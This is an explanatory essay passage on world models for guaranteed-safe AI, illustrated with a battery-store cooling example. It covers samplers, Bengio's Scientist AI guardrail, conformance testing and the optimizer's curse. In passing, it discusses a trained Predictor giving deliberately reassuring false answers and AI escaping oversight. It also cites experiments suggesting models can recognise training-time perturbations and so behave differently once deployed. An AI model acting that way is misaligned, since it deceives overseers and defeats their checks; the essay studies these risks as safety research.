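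A sampler avoids this sum by drawing theories at random, each with a frequency equal to its posterior probability. If a quarter of the samples are the theory that combines a clogged filter and a worn fan, that theory has a probability of about 25%.

Generative flow networks are neural networks that learn to sample in this way, by building each theory one piece at a time. Suppose the battery cells are cooling badly, and there are four possible explanations:

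| Explanation | Weight | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither fault | 1 | 8% |
| Clogged filter only | 6 | 50% |
| Worn fan only | 2 | 17% |
| Both faults | 3 | 25% |

The weights are like litres of water. Twelve litres enter at an empty theory, the water divides wherever the network could add a fault or stop, and each finished theory must receive as many litres as its weight. Two routes lead to "both faults", because either fault can come first, and in this example each route carries 1.5 litres. One litre therefore stops at the empty theory, 7.5 litres flow towards the filter and 3.5 towards the fan. Of the 7.5 litres, 6 stop at "clogged filter only" and 1.5 continue to "both faults".

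At each step, the sampler chooses among its options in proportion to their flow. It adds the clogged filter first with probability 7.5/12, or 62.5%, and then stops with probability 6/7.5, or 80%. Multiplying the two gives 50%, the correct posterior. The network doesn't need to be given the total of 12. During training, it adjusts its flow estimates until the flow into each partial theory equals the flow out, and each finished theory receives a flow equal to its weight.

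Sequential Monte Carlo is another way to sample theories, and it suits data that arrive over time. The algorithm might start with 1,000 theories drawn from the prior. After each observation, it multiplies each theory's weight by the probability the theory gave that observation. When a few theories hold most of the weight, the algorithm draws a new set of 1,000 from the old one, copying high-weight theories several times and dropping low-weight ones. Many versions then alter some of the copies slightly to explore similar theories.

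Researchers have used this method to infer theories written as probabilistic programs, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest combining it with neural networks. A trained network can guide the sampling towards promising theories, and the samples can then serve as training data. Dalrymple and colleagues would also favour theories that a program can translate into ordinary language and back with little error, so that people can inspect them.

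### The theory that no sample contains

Both methods improve with more computation. Dalrymple and colleagues expect a flow network to converge to the true posterior as it grows or trains for longer, and sequential Monte Carlo converges as the number of samples increases. Both claims describe behavior in the limit, so an engineer can't use them to judge how close a particular run has come to it.

Suppose the flow network never adds a worn fan early in its training. It then encounters only two finished theories, "neither fault" and "clogged filter only", with weights of 1 and 6. If it sends seven litres in and none towards the fan, the flows balance at every point it has visited, so its measured error is zero. It gives the clogged filter a probability of 86% and a worn fan a probability of zero, although the true probability that the fan is worn, with or without a clogged filter, is 42%.

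Forcing the network to make some choices at random would soon reveal the fan in this example, but random choices can reach only a tiny fraction of the diagrams when there are four quintillion.

Sequential Monte Carlo can lose a theory. If a theory has one copy among 1,000 and predicts about as well as the average, it has a 37% chance of disappearing in a random redraw. After ten redraws, the chance that it has gone is about 84%. A theory that includes the defect that makes cells heat up suddenly after 300 charging cycles can be lost this way. It predicts nothing unusual for the first 299 cycles, so the algorithm may have no copy left when the evidence for it arrives.

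Even a perfect sampler has a 37% chance of missing a theory with a posterior probability of 0.1% in 1,000 samples. The cautious bound that Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2024 uses the highest risk among the plausible theories, so it is too low if the sampler misses the most dangerous one.

Testing the learned distribution against published models, as level 2 requires, can reveal some of these gaps. An engineer who checked the faulty flow network's probability for worn fans would find zero and know something was wrong. This works well for theories that somebody has already thought of. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest estimating the network's error by sampling, but if the samples come from the same network, they will miss the same theories.

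### Neural simulators

A neural simulator predicts a system's next state from its current state and a proposed action, without using theories. Training adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers to reduce the average error on recorded data. To predict ten minutes ahead in one-minute steps, the simulator uses each predicted state as the input for the next step, so errors can build up. If each step comes out 0.1 degrees too cool, the forecast can be about one degree too low after ten steps.

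This approach needs no equations, so it can learn patterns that nobody knows how to write down. But a low average error on recorded data doesn't show that the simulator predicts the effects of new actions. Suppose the old thermostat ran the fans fastest when the batteries were charging hardest, and the log doesn't include the charging rate. Fast fans then coincide with rising temperatures. A network could predict the log accurately by learning that fast fans warm the cells, and a planner using it would slow the fans to prevent overheating.

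A verifier can prove some facts about a neural simulator. If the network is small enough, the verifier might prove that the predicted next temperature is below 46 degrees whenever the cells start between 30 and 45 degrees with the fans at full speed. But this proof doesn't limit how far the predictions can be from the real temperatures.

Dalrymple and colleagues put black-box simulators at level 1, just above having no world model. Their general remarks about world models explain why. They want people to be able to audit a model's assumptions, or at least monitor them during use, and a black box has no list of assumptions. They also warn that many machine-learning methods are confidently wrong in new situations. A powerful AI is likely to create such situations, so its world model would often have to work outside its training data.

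Neural networks can still be useful for modelling despite their low rating. A flow network, for example, is a neural network whose output is a theory that people can read and a verifier can reason about. It would be much harder to trust if it produced only temperatures.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio has proposed a "Scientist AI" that is meant to apply Bayesian prediction to almost any statement in ordinary language. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most formal version. Its core is the Predictor, a neural network that takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025, is trying to build it.

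The design starts with the training data. A language model trained on a maintenance log learns to write sentences like those in the log. If a technician wrote on Monday that the filters had been replaced, the Predictor's training data would instead contain the statement that the technician wrote this, with the date and source. The claim that the filters were replaced becomes a separate, unobserved statement, and the Predictor has to estimate its probability from the rest of the evidence, such as how well the cells cooled on Tuesday.

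Bengio and colleagues call this step contextualization. It reserves plain factual statements for direct measurements, the results of computations, proven theorems and hypotheses. This is meant to keep the Predictor from repeating popular claims as facts and from picking up human drives, such as self-preservation, by imitating human writing. The paper sets requirements for contextualization but doesn't provide an algorithm. Sorting the data may be difficult even for simple equipment, since a temperature reading is a direct measurement of the cells only if the sensor works.

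The Predictor can answer directly or use a second component, the Explainer, which proposes unobserved statements relevant to the question. For the battery store, it might propose "the filter is clogged". If the Predictor gives this a probability of 30%, and estimates the risk of overheating at 2% with a clogged filter and 0.5% with a clean one, the combined risk is 0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 0.5%, or 0.95%. An engineer can see which statements the answer relies on and challenge the 30% estimate. When a source makes a claim, the Explainer must also propose the statement that the claim is true.

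The Explainer can miss a relevant statement, just as a sampler can miss a theory. Bengio and colleagues assume that the candidates include a correct causal model, which is plausible because computer programs of any length are candidates. But a computer with limited time may not find that model.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

A forecaster who can influence events can cheat by making their own predictions come true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer playing for Brazil in the World Cup, who could predict that Brazil will lose and then throw the match. Scientist AI's training must therefore be "consequence-invariant", meaning that nothing in it may reward or select a Predictor for what happens after people use its answers. Developers couldn't choose between two saved versions by comparing how their forecasts turned out in use, but they could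 record those outcomes as data for a later training run.

The Predictor may still be asked what its own answers would cause, and sometimes no answer is correct. Suppose the battery staff turn up the fans whenever the announced risk of overheating is 1% or more, which lowers the actual risk from 3% to 0.2%. Announcing 3% would then make the risk 0.2%, announcing 0.2% would leave it at 3%, and no other number would be accurate either.

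Scientist AI handles such cases with the scaffold, ordinary code around the Predictor that follows rules people can audit. If no forecast is consistent with its own effects, the scaffold can choose one that comes close. Here that would be 1%, which is 0.8 percentage points too high. In other cases, several forecasts are consistent, and *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proposes set-valued predictions as a complement to Scientist AI.

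*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* describes an extreme version of this problem. An agent looks up a safety predictor's verdict on itself, then runs a harmless program if the verdict is "unsafe" and a dangerous one if the verdict is "safe". Every algorithm that always answers "safe" or "unsafe" is wrong about some agent of this kind. This theorem doesn't cover a predictor that may decline to answer, as Scientist AI can.

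### The guardrail and its threshold

The scaffold also uses the Predictor as a guardrail. LawZero gives the example of someone who asks whether a certain procedure would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance. Before releasing that number, the scaffold uses the Predictor to estimate how much doing so would raise the probability of harm. If the increase is too large, the scaffold returns "noprediction" instead.

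The formal rule measures the increase in log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)). It therefore limits relative risk, unlike the battery operator's fixed limit of 1%. Suppose the alternative to the AI's plan is the backup controller, which has a 0.2% risk of overheating. Going from 0.2% to 1% raises the log-odds by about 1.62, so the operator might set the threshold at 1.62. If a heatwave raised the backup's risk to 0.8%, the same threshold would allow the AI's plan a risk of up to 3.9%.

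The rule also assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, but at a battery store, doing nothing could leave the fans off. Bengio and colleagues say that a system that takes actions needs a safe default action, such as the one the backup controller provides, and that cases where abstaining is risky need separate analysis. They also note that the risks of many individually acceptable decisions can add up to an unacceptable risk. If each of the 1,440 decisions in a day adds a 0.001% chance of fire, the added chance over the day is about 1.4%.

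This kind of guardrail relies on estimates, whereas the gatekeeper in the earlier examples requires a proof. *AI Safety* (2026) discusses Scientist AI favorably, as one part of a wider architecture to be combined with independent verification and operational controls.

### How much the safety theorem proves

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents the 2026 paper as "a formal safety case". The paper's main theorem concerns the risk that training accidentally produces a Predictor that behaves as if it had a harmful goal. Such a Predictor would have to repeatedly give falsely reassuring answers that kept one harmful plan going.

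The proof sorts all possible Predictors into bands with nearly the same training error. Let R be the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band before training starts, when the network's settings are random. Let C be the largest factor by which training can increase that fraction within a band. At every stage of training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

For example, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The proof takes only a few lines, so the safety case depends on the arguments that R and C are small.

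Bengio and colleagues illustrate R with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To cause severe harm to 100 healthy users, the guardrail might have to miss 100 dangerous turns in each user's conversations, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of Predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, only one in 10^20,000 would make all 10,000. C should be small because the training contains no signal that leads towards harm.

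The theorem doesn't assume that errors are independent, and real errors often have a common cause. A Predictor that wrongly treats the battery store's filters as clean will underestimate the risk on every hot afternoon. That one mistake could produce thousands of matching errors and make R far larger than in the chatbot calculation. Bengio and colleagues say that neither R nor C can be computed in practice. Researchers could refute a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous Predictors in one band, but failing to find any wouldn't confirm it.

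The theorem also gives limited help with ordinary accidents. It covers harms that require many coordinated errors, such as an AI escaping human oversight, but a single wrong answer may be enough to cause a battery fire. It also excludes mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power. Finally, it measures danger by the Bayesian posterior, so a Predictor that ignores a manufacturing defect can count as safe if the data contain no sign of the defect.

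The paper's accuracy results leave a similar gap. One result is that, as computation grows, the proportion of cases in which the Predictor is much more confident than the exact posterior shrinks towards zero, provided that the Predictor converges to the posterior on the questions people ask. An example of such a case is the Predictor estimating a risk below 1% when the posterior probability is above 2%. But the remaining cases could be the rare ones that matter most, such as a fan failure during a heatwave.

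Most of the Predictor's training data consists of claims, so it might not learn the difference between "the filter is clean" and "people say the filter is clean". Bengio and colleagues argue that the truth of a claim helps to explain many records at once, so training should favour learning it. They treat this as an assumption to test, for example by asking the Predictor about both versions of the same statement.

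Another worry is that the network might contain knowledge that never appears in its answers. The researchers reply that the Explainer has to put its reasons into words and that those reasons must improve the predictions. They accept that this is only a partial solution, since some internal knowledge may be impossible to put into words.

### What LawZero has built and measured

LawZero has grown quickly, although its main published result is a theory. It had about 40 staff in July 2026, according to *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026). Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from NVIDIA for training and evaluating core components of Scientist AI. In September, Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million to LawZero.

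LawZero's immediate aim is a guardrail that attaches to other companies' models. It hasn't settled on a final product, and Patriquin quotes its vice-president of operations as saying there are "multiple pathways". Be Giant's enthusiastic November 2026 article *How to keep AI in check?* says LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

The measurements on LawZero's research page are of ordinary language models. Researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, either by switching off part of the activity or by adding random noise, and then asked the model to identify the sentence. Models with 8 billion to 32 billion parameters could do this easily, often with perfect accuracy. They could also learn from examples in the prompt to distinguish the two kinds of disturbance.

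Developers sometimes use the first kind during training, so a model might be able to use it as a sign of training. This is relevant to the worry that an AI could behave well in training and differently afterwards, but it isn't evidence about how well a Scientist AI would predict.

Starting the Predictor from an existing language model could be a quick route to a product, but it could also weaken the test of the idea. Bengio and colleagues don't want to start this way, because that model's training data would not have been contextualized. They think experiments that do so could still show whether the method improves safety and accuracy. Good results from a guardrail built this way would be encouraging, but it could still have behaviors left over from the original model.

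### Accuracy, readability and uncertainty

The methods differ most in what they give to the people and programs that have to check them.

| Method | Accuracy | Readability | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program written by a language model | Depends on finding the right rule, and a wrong rule can fit the same log | High if the code stays short and clear | Only what the program includes, so a single best program can hide doubt |
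| Sampled causal theories | Approaches the exact posterior with more computation, but a run can miss theories | Each theory may be readable, though there can be thousands | Built in, for the theories that the sampler finds |
| Neural simulator | Can be high on familiar data and poor for new actions | Low | Often overconfident in new situations |
| Scientist AI | Unmeasured | The Explainer's statements are readable, but the network that assigns the probabilities is not | A probability for each statement, which depends on the prior |

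The last entry matters for a cautious gatekeeper because a Predictor's risk estimate of 0.95% doesn't show whether another reasonable prior would have given 0.9% or 3%. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* identifies credal sets as the classical way to represent this kind of uncertainty. A developer could also train several Predictors with different priors and use the highest risk estimate, but this would take more compute and produce more false alarms.

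For a proof about the battery store, a readable program is the best starting point, because an engineer can correct it and a verifier can analyze it. The program still needs ranges in place of its exact numbers. Sampled theories can help set those ranges and may suggest causes that the program left out. A neural simulator can flag minutes when its forecast differs sharply from the program's. The engineer would then have to find out which forecast was wrong.

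## Testing a world model against data

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, objects in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that world models don't remove the hard part of AI safety: "you've just moved it around a bit". Proponents still have to convince people that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't be a problem.

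The objection is correct, but moving a problem can be worthwhile if it becomes easier. It is very hard to test whether an AI is safe, but an engineer can measure in an afternoon whether the fans at half speed cool the cells by at least 0.5 degrees a step. Threat modelling has the same difficulty, because a list of threats to the battery store also rests on beliefs about fans, filters and cells. How much moving the problem helps depends on what data can show about a model.

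### Predicting new data

The most familiar test compares the model's predictions with measurements that the modeller didn't use to build it. How strict the test is depends on which measurements are held out. If an engineer sets aside random minutes from the battery log, each one has neighbours in the training data with almost the same temperature, so even a poor model will do well. Setting aside whole days is stricter, and setting aside every day above 30 degrees is stricter still, because it tests the model in hotter weather than any in the training data.

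No part of the old thermostat's log is a good test of how well a model predicts the effects of new actions. If a network wrongly learns from this log that fast fans warm the cells, it will still predict the held-out days well, because the same pattern holds there. To expose the mistake, engineers would have to set the fan speeds themselves and record what happens. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, makes this distinction between correlation and causation for self-driving cars. A model may learn that poor visibility is correlated with collisions, but a safety argument depends on how the risk changes when visibility itself gets worse.

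A model that gives probabilities should also be calibrated, meaning that events it gives a 5% chance happen about 5% of the time. If it gives a 5% chance of overheating for each of 1,000 hot minutes at the battery store, about 50 of them should end in overheating, though the count will vary by chance, usually between 36 and 64.

A calibrated model can still be useless. In the three-state model with p at 0.02 and q at 0.05, the store overheats in about 0.1% of minutes. A forecaster who announced a 0.1% risk every minute would be calibrated, even though the risk in the next minute is 5% when the store is hot and zero when it is normal.

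### Conformance testing

A gatekeeper needs a model that allows whatever the store actually does, but the model doesn't have to predict it exactly. In conformance testing, engineers run the system and check whether its behaviour stays within the range the model allows. A single reliable reading outside that range shows that the model is wrong.

*Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) distinguishes three versions of this test. Reachset conformance requires every measurement to lie in the range that the model allows at that step. Trace conformance is stricter and requires the model to be able to produce the whole sequence of measurements in one run. Simulation conformance applies the same requirement to the system's internal states, so engineers have to measure those too.

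In the battery model, for example, a sensor might have a fixed error of up to one degree. If a cell stays at 40 degrees and the sensor reads 41 and then 39, each reading is within range, so the model passes the reachset test. It fails the trace test because no fixed error produces both readings. The weaker reachset test is enough for a specification that only forbids reaching 50 degrees. A specification about the order of events, such as "a high reading is never followed by a lower fan speed", needs the trace test.

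The paper's method starts from an engineer's ordinary equations and adds margins of error to the starting state and the inputs. An optimisation program then finds margins that keep the predicted ranges small while covering every recorded run. If the engineer fits d margins to n runs, the model covers a new run with an average probability of at least 1 − d/(n + 1). For a pendulum with five margins, 500 runs are enough to show, with more than 99.9999% confidence, that the model covers at least 95% of new runs. Raising the coverage to 98% takes about 1,160 runs. Models fitted to 200 recorded runs of an industrial robot covered about 98% of new ones.

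That would be too little for the battery store, because the operator accepts only a 1% risk of overheating in total. If 2% of ten-minute runs fall outside the model, all of them could end in overheating. The first battery proof uses 0.5%, which leaves 0.5% for runs that the model fails to cover. With five margins and the same confidence, showing that no more than 0.5% of runs fall outside the model takes about 4,700 runs, or more than a month of continuous testing. The runs must also be independent samples of the conditions in which the store will operate. Lützow and colleagues state that the guarantee no longer holds if operating conditions change.

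Engineers can test the parts of a system separately. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lützow, Urbano and colleagues, 2026) proves that reachset conformance is preserved when models are joined in series, in parallel or in a feedback loop, and demonstrates the approach on a test bench for car brakes. With three subsystems that each come in four variants, engineers would need 12 analyses instead of 64. The chances of error still add up, so if each of the three models has a 2% chance of failing to capture its part's behavior, the chance that at least one fails can be as high as 6%.

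### A term for the model's own error

Instead of widening a range, a modeller can estimate how wrong the model is and add that to the prediction. In 2001 Kennedy and O’Hagan, in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, proposed an influential way to do this. They use "calibration" in a different sense, for adjusting a model's parameters until it fits observations. In simplified form, their method treats each measurement as a sum:

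measurement = model output at the best parameter values + model error + measurement error.

The middle term represents the systematic mismatch that may remain even with the best parameters. For the battery store, the heat equation might be accurate when the outside air is at 20 degrees but predict cell temperatures 0.8 degrees too low at 30. The method estimates this pattern from the data and corrects for it. Its predictions are less certain at 40 degrees, where there are no measurements. Kennedy and O'Hagan tried the method on data from a release of radiation at Tomsk in Russia.

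The data may not show whether a mismatch comes from a wrong parameter or from model error. The missing 0.8 degrees could mean that the fans are weaker than the engineer assumed, or that the equation leaves out heat from the roof. *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O’Hagan calibration model* (2017) cites a proof that the method can give unreasonable parameter estimates. Unreasonable estimates may do little harm to predictions in familiar weather, but they matter more if an engineer takes the fan's cooling rate from the model and uses it in a proof about a different fan speed.

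The method also produces a probability distribution for the error rather than a hard limit. A verifier can use this distribution, but the resulting guarantee depends on the modeller's assumptions about how smoothly the error varies between measured points.

### How much data a small risk needs

The battery operator most needs to know q, the chance that a hot store overheats in the next minute. If q were 0.08, the chance of 36 hot episodes in a row without overheating would be 0.92^36, or just under 5%. So if engineers watch 36 hot episodes and see no overheating, they can say with 95% confidence that q is below 0.08. A normal store becomes hot about once in 50 steps, so observing 36 episodes takes about 1,800 steps.

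| Claim to support with 95% confidence | Hot episodes without overheating | Steps | Time at one store |
|---|---|---|---|
| q is below 0.08 | 36 | 1,800 | 30 hours |
| q is below 0.05 | 59 | 3,000 | 2 days |
| q is below 0.01 | 299 | 15,000 | 10 days |
| q is below 0.001 | about 3,000 | 150,000 | 3.5 months |

As a rule of thumb, n clean trials support an upper bound of about 3/n. Thirty hours of clean data would not be enough for the operator's specification. Even if p is exactly 0.02, a q of 0.08 gives a ten-step risk of 1.4%, which is over the specification's limit. The test is also hard to pass. A store whose true q is 0.05 meets the specification but has only a 16% chance of getting through 36 hot episodes without overheating.

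These figures depend on the assumptions that q is the same in every episode and that the episodes are independent. Thirty-six hot minutes on one August afternoon are closer to one observation than to 36 independent ones. The engineers must also set the number of episodes in advance, record every overheating, and test with the controller and in the weather that the store will have. A hundred identical stores could collect 150,000 steps in about a day, but if that day is mild, the engineers will learn little from it about a heatwave.

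In a similar example, Dalrymple and colleagues say that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a safety driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. This estimate is somewhat generous, because a car that fails on average once in a million miles has a 37% chance of covering that distance without a failure. At 95% confidence, the upper limit is three failures per million miles. Dalrymple and colleagues add that the result may stop holding if other drivers get used to self-driving cars and become more aggressive around them.

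Testing alone cannot show that the most critical systems are reliable enough. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) cite a typical target of less than one failure in a billion demands. A controller that makes one decision a minute would have to run for about 5,700 years without a failure to show this. To meet such targets, engineers also rely on a detailed understanding of how the system works and what could make it fail. Bloomfield and Rushby think such an understanding is currently infeasible for machine learning, and they call the proposals for guaranteed safe AI speculative.

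Their argument also offers some support for world models, which are a way to write down such understanding. If the store overheats only when two fans both fail, engineers can test each fan separately. About 100 trials per fan without a failure show that each fails less than 3% of the time. If the failures are independent, engineers can then conclude with about 90% confidence that both fans fail together less than 0.1% of the time. That takes 200 trials instead of 3,000 episodes. But a single power cut can stop both fans, so the saving depends on the failures being independent, which the 200 trials didn't test.

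### Why searching for good plans defeats a test

A model can pass all these tests and still fail once an AI searches it for good plans. For example, an AI might consider 1,000 cooling plans, each with a true risk of 2%. If the model's estimates are right on average, but each has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, about 23 plans will appear to meet the 1% limit, although none does. The lowest estimate will be about 0.4%.

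The chance of such a mistake is only 2.3% for one plan chosen in advance, but with 30 plans to choose from, the chance that at least one wrongly passes is about half. The AI doesn't have to be malicious for this to happen. It picks the plan with the lowest estimated risk, and the plans with the lowest estimates are disproportionately ones whose risk the model underestimates.

This effect is called the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) describes one remedy, judging the chosen policy by recorded outcomes that were not used in the optimisation. A second model is a weaker check because it can share the first model's mistakes. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) finds that model-based evaluation stays biased even when researchers train one model to choose a policy and another,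 on separate data, to judge it. If both models leave out the exhaust vent next to the intake, a plan that looks good only because of that omission will look good in the second model too.

A proof based on a credal set avoids the curse if the set contains the true distribution, because the worst-case bound then holds for every plan, however the AI found it. But a statistical guarantee that the model covers 98% of runs applies only to runs like those in the test, and an AI that searches for cheap plans may steer the store towards the other 2%.

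*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if one policy scores higher than another under the model but lower in reality. It proves that, on any set of policies that includes a continuous range of options, every model is exploitable unless it ranks all the policies exactly as they rank in reality or gives them all the same score. The theorem covers systems with finitely many states and actions.

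A reversal may be too small to matter, so the paper also gives a limit on how far ahead an agent can plan before large reversals become possible. Let δ be the largest error in the model's probabilities for the next state, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step. If the effective planning horizon is shorter than √(τ/δ) steps, one policy can't be better than another by more than τ in the model and worse by more than τ in reality. With δ at 0.001 and τ at 0.1, the limit is ten steps. Doubling the limit for the same τ requires reducing δ to a quarter of its value.

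### What happens when robots learn in a flawed model

Researchers have measured this problem in robotics, where they often train robots inside learned world models and then try them on real hardware. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) altered successful demonstrations, for example by weakening the grip or releasing an object early. They ran the altered actions to see which failed, then had the models predict the outcomes.

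In one group of simulated tasks, a model predicted success for about 80% of 484 action sequences that failed, and it was no better than chance at telling failures from successes. On a physical arm, a model further trained only on successful demonstrations produced success-like predictions for 27 of 30 failures. A likely reason is that such demonstrations show one action per situation, so the model can fit them without learning what a different action would do.

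Xu and colleagues then trained the models on the altered actions and their true outcomes. On the physical arm, the number of failed actions for which the models predicted success-like outcomes fell to 10 of 30 in one retrained model and 12 of 30 in another. In the simulated tasks, the rate fell from 80% to 30%, but the share of successful actions wrongly predicted to fail rose from 31% to 38%. On another group of tasks, one model predicted success for only 2.5% of failures, but only because it predicted failure for almost every action, including 99% of the successes.

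Errors like these affect what a robot learns. *GroundedDream* (2026) compared three versions of a robot's policy in 600 physical trials across four tasks. The starting policy succeeded in 31% of trials, the version trained by reinforcement learning in an uncorrected world model in 39%, and the version given the same kind of training in a corrected model in 51%. In *A Case of Mistaken Identity* (2026), repairing a world model raised the real-world success rate from 46% to 76.5%. The robot's operator didn't know which policy was running. The largest gain, from 14% to 62%, came in a two-step task.

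These comparisons show that model errors reduce real performance, but they don't separate the loss caused by policies exploiting those errors from the loss caused by learning in an inaccurate model. In *GroundedDream*, even the flawed model helped overall.

### The gap between simulation and reality

A gatekeeper needs an estimate of the absolute level of risk, which is what simulators estimate worst. In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), every robot policy succeeded more often in simulation than in reality, by 9 to 31 percentage points. When simulated and real trials were paired, 57 pairs succeeded only in simulation and 10 only in reality. One policy put an object in a bin in all nine simulated trials but in only three of nine real ones. The real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so the robot easily knocked it out of place.

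Simulations can also underestimate real success. In *DREAM* (2026), simulated success was mostly 7 to 14 points below real success. In *SimFoundry* (2026), a policy that stacked dishes in every real trial succeeded in only 34% of simulated trials. An engineer therefore can't correct for the gap by always subtracting a few points from simulated results.

Simulators are much better at ranking policies than at predicting their success rates. *SimFoundry* ranked the dish-stacking policies without a reversal, despite getting their success rates badly wrong. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) reports correlations of at least 0.897 between simulated and real success, even for soft objects. A ranking helps a developer choose between two robots, but knowing which of two plans is safer doesn't help a battery operator much if both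 might be over the limit.

A model can also agree well with the data on average but disagree in particular cases. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) warns that a simulated trial may correlate poorly with a real one from the same starting position. The researchers averaged 20 simulated runs from points within a two-centimetre square to get a steadier comparison.

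World models are less reliable when conditions change. *GreenWAM* (2026) reviewed 20 robot failures in familiar scenes and 20 in altered ones. In 19 of the familiar-scene failures, the robot's model had correctly predicted the failed outcome, so the fault lay in the choice of action. In the altered scenes, 13 of the failures came from misperceiving the scene or mispredicting the outcome.

None of these simulators was designed to overestimate risk, as a gatekeeper's world model would be. The results don't show that a cautious model is impossible, but they suggest how wide its margins might have to be for tasks that involve contact between objects. Margins of 9 to 31 points would be far too wide for a 1% limit.

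### Can anyone validate a model of an open system?

Some critics think no amount of testing could be enough. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz argued in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (1994) that it is impossible to verify or validate a numerical model of a natural system. They used "verification" to mean showing that the model is true of the world, not proving facts about the model. At the time, governments were using such models to judge, for example, whether a nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada would be safe.

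Only a closed system, such as a piece of mathematics, can be proven true. A groundwater model, by contrast, depends on how easily water moves through rock, which nobody can measure everywhere. If a prediction fails, the fault may be in the theory or in any of the supporting assumptions. A successful prediction doesn't prove the model either, because a different model might have predicted the same thing, or two errors may have cancelled out.

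This can easily happen at the battery store. Charging actually heats the hottest cell by 1.2 degrees per step, and the fans cool it by 0.5. A model with 0.9 degrees of heating and 0.2 of cooling gives the same net rise of 0.7, so it matches every reading taken while the fans run. If the fans stop with the cell at 41 degrees, the model predicts 48.2 degrees after eight steps, but the real cell reaches 50.6.

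Oreskes and colleagues are also sceptical of held-out data. Modellers commonly tune a model on one part of the data and test it on another, but the model usually does badly on the test, so they tune it again. The second part is then no longer a test, and Oreskes and colleagues call the result "forced empirical adequacy". They do accept that data can confirm a model by degrees. The more numerous and varied the successful predictions, the more probable it is that the model is sound, but the next observation could always contradict it.

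Other modellers disagreed about what validation should mean. Rykiel (1996) reviewed the literature on ecological models and found that some authors considered validation essential, some considered it impossible, and some thought models could only be invalidated. Engineers usually set a more modest standard. TU Delft's teaching text *Verification, Calibration and Validation* treats a model as a simplification that needs only enough accuracy to answer the question at hand.

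A sound overapproximation lowers the standard further in one respect, because the modeller needn't choose between rival explanations. The battery model could allow heating of up to 1.2 degrees and cooling of as little as 0.2, which covers both explanations of the data. But these wider ranges raise the upper bound after ten steps at half speed from 48 to 51 degrees, so the proof fails.

Engineers can also switch the fans off for two minutes while the cells are cool and measure the heating on its own, which settles the matter. Geologists can rarely do a test like this, and nobody can run ten thousand years of groundwater flow to see which model was right. Oreskes's argument is therefore much less damaging to models of equipment that people can take apart and test than to models of an ecosystem or an economy.

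Researchers who develop conformance testing accept the logical core of this argument in engineering too. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) says that engineers can check conformance for the samples they have but can't prove it in general. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that if nobody can model a system accurately enough to ensure that it is safe, then presumably nobody can ensure its safety by other means either. This is a reasonable answer to someone who prefers a different kind of guarantee, but it doesn't address the view that the AI shouldn't have the job.

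### A small error at every step

If we can never rule out that a model is wrong, a safety claim should include the chance that it is. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* does this with the formula (1 − ε)^n, where n is the number of steps and ε is an upper bound on the chance that the model is wrong in any one of them. The formula gives a lower bound on the chance that the model is right in every step. With an ε of 0.001, that bound is 99% over ten steps but only 37% over 1,000 steps, which take less than 17 hours at the battery store.

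The 37% bound means that the proof no longer gives much assurance. The store may still be unlikely to overheat, since most model errors are harmless. The next table shows how accurate the model must be to keep the bound at 99%, and how many steps engineers would have to observe without an error to claim that accuracy with 95% confidence.

| Period | Steps | Bound with ε at 0.001 | Largest ε for a 99% bound | Error-free steps needed |
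|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes | 10 | 99% | 0.001 | 3,000 |
| 17 hours | 1,000 | 37% | 0.00001 | 300,000 |
| One year | 525,600 | Practically zero | 0.00000002 | 160 million |

The required test is always about 300 times as long as the period the claim covers. To support a claim about a year of operation, one store would need 300 years of error-free data.

The formula also assumes that, whenever the model has been right so far, its chance of being wrong in the next step is at most ε. If engineers know only the overall error rate for each step, errors at different steps could rarely occur in the same run, and the guaranteed bound is 1 − nε. For 1,000 steps with ε at 0.001, this bound is zero.

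However, many serious errors are present from the start rather than arising anew each minute. A model that leaves out the exhaust vent is wrong at every step. If engineers are 99.9% sure that the model has no such flaw, and nothing else can go wrong, then the bound is 99.9% whether the system runs for a day or a year. This is far better than the bound the formula gives, but engineers can't justify the 99.9% by counting errors at one store, because the store has only one exhaust vent, which the model either includes or omits.

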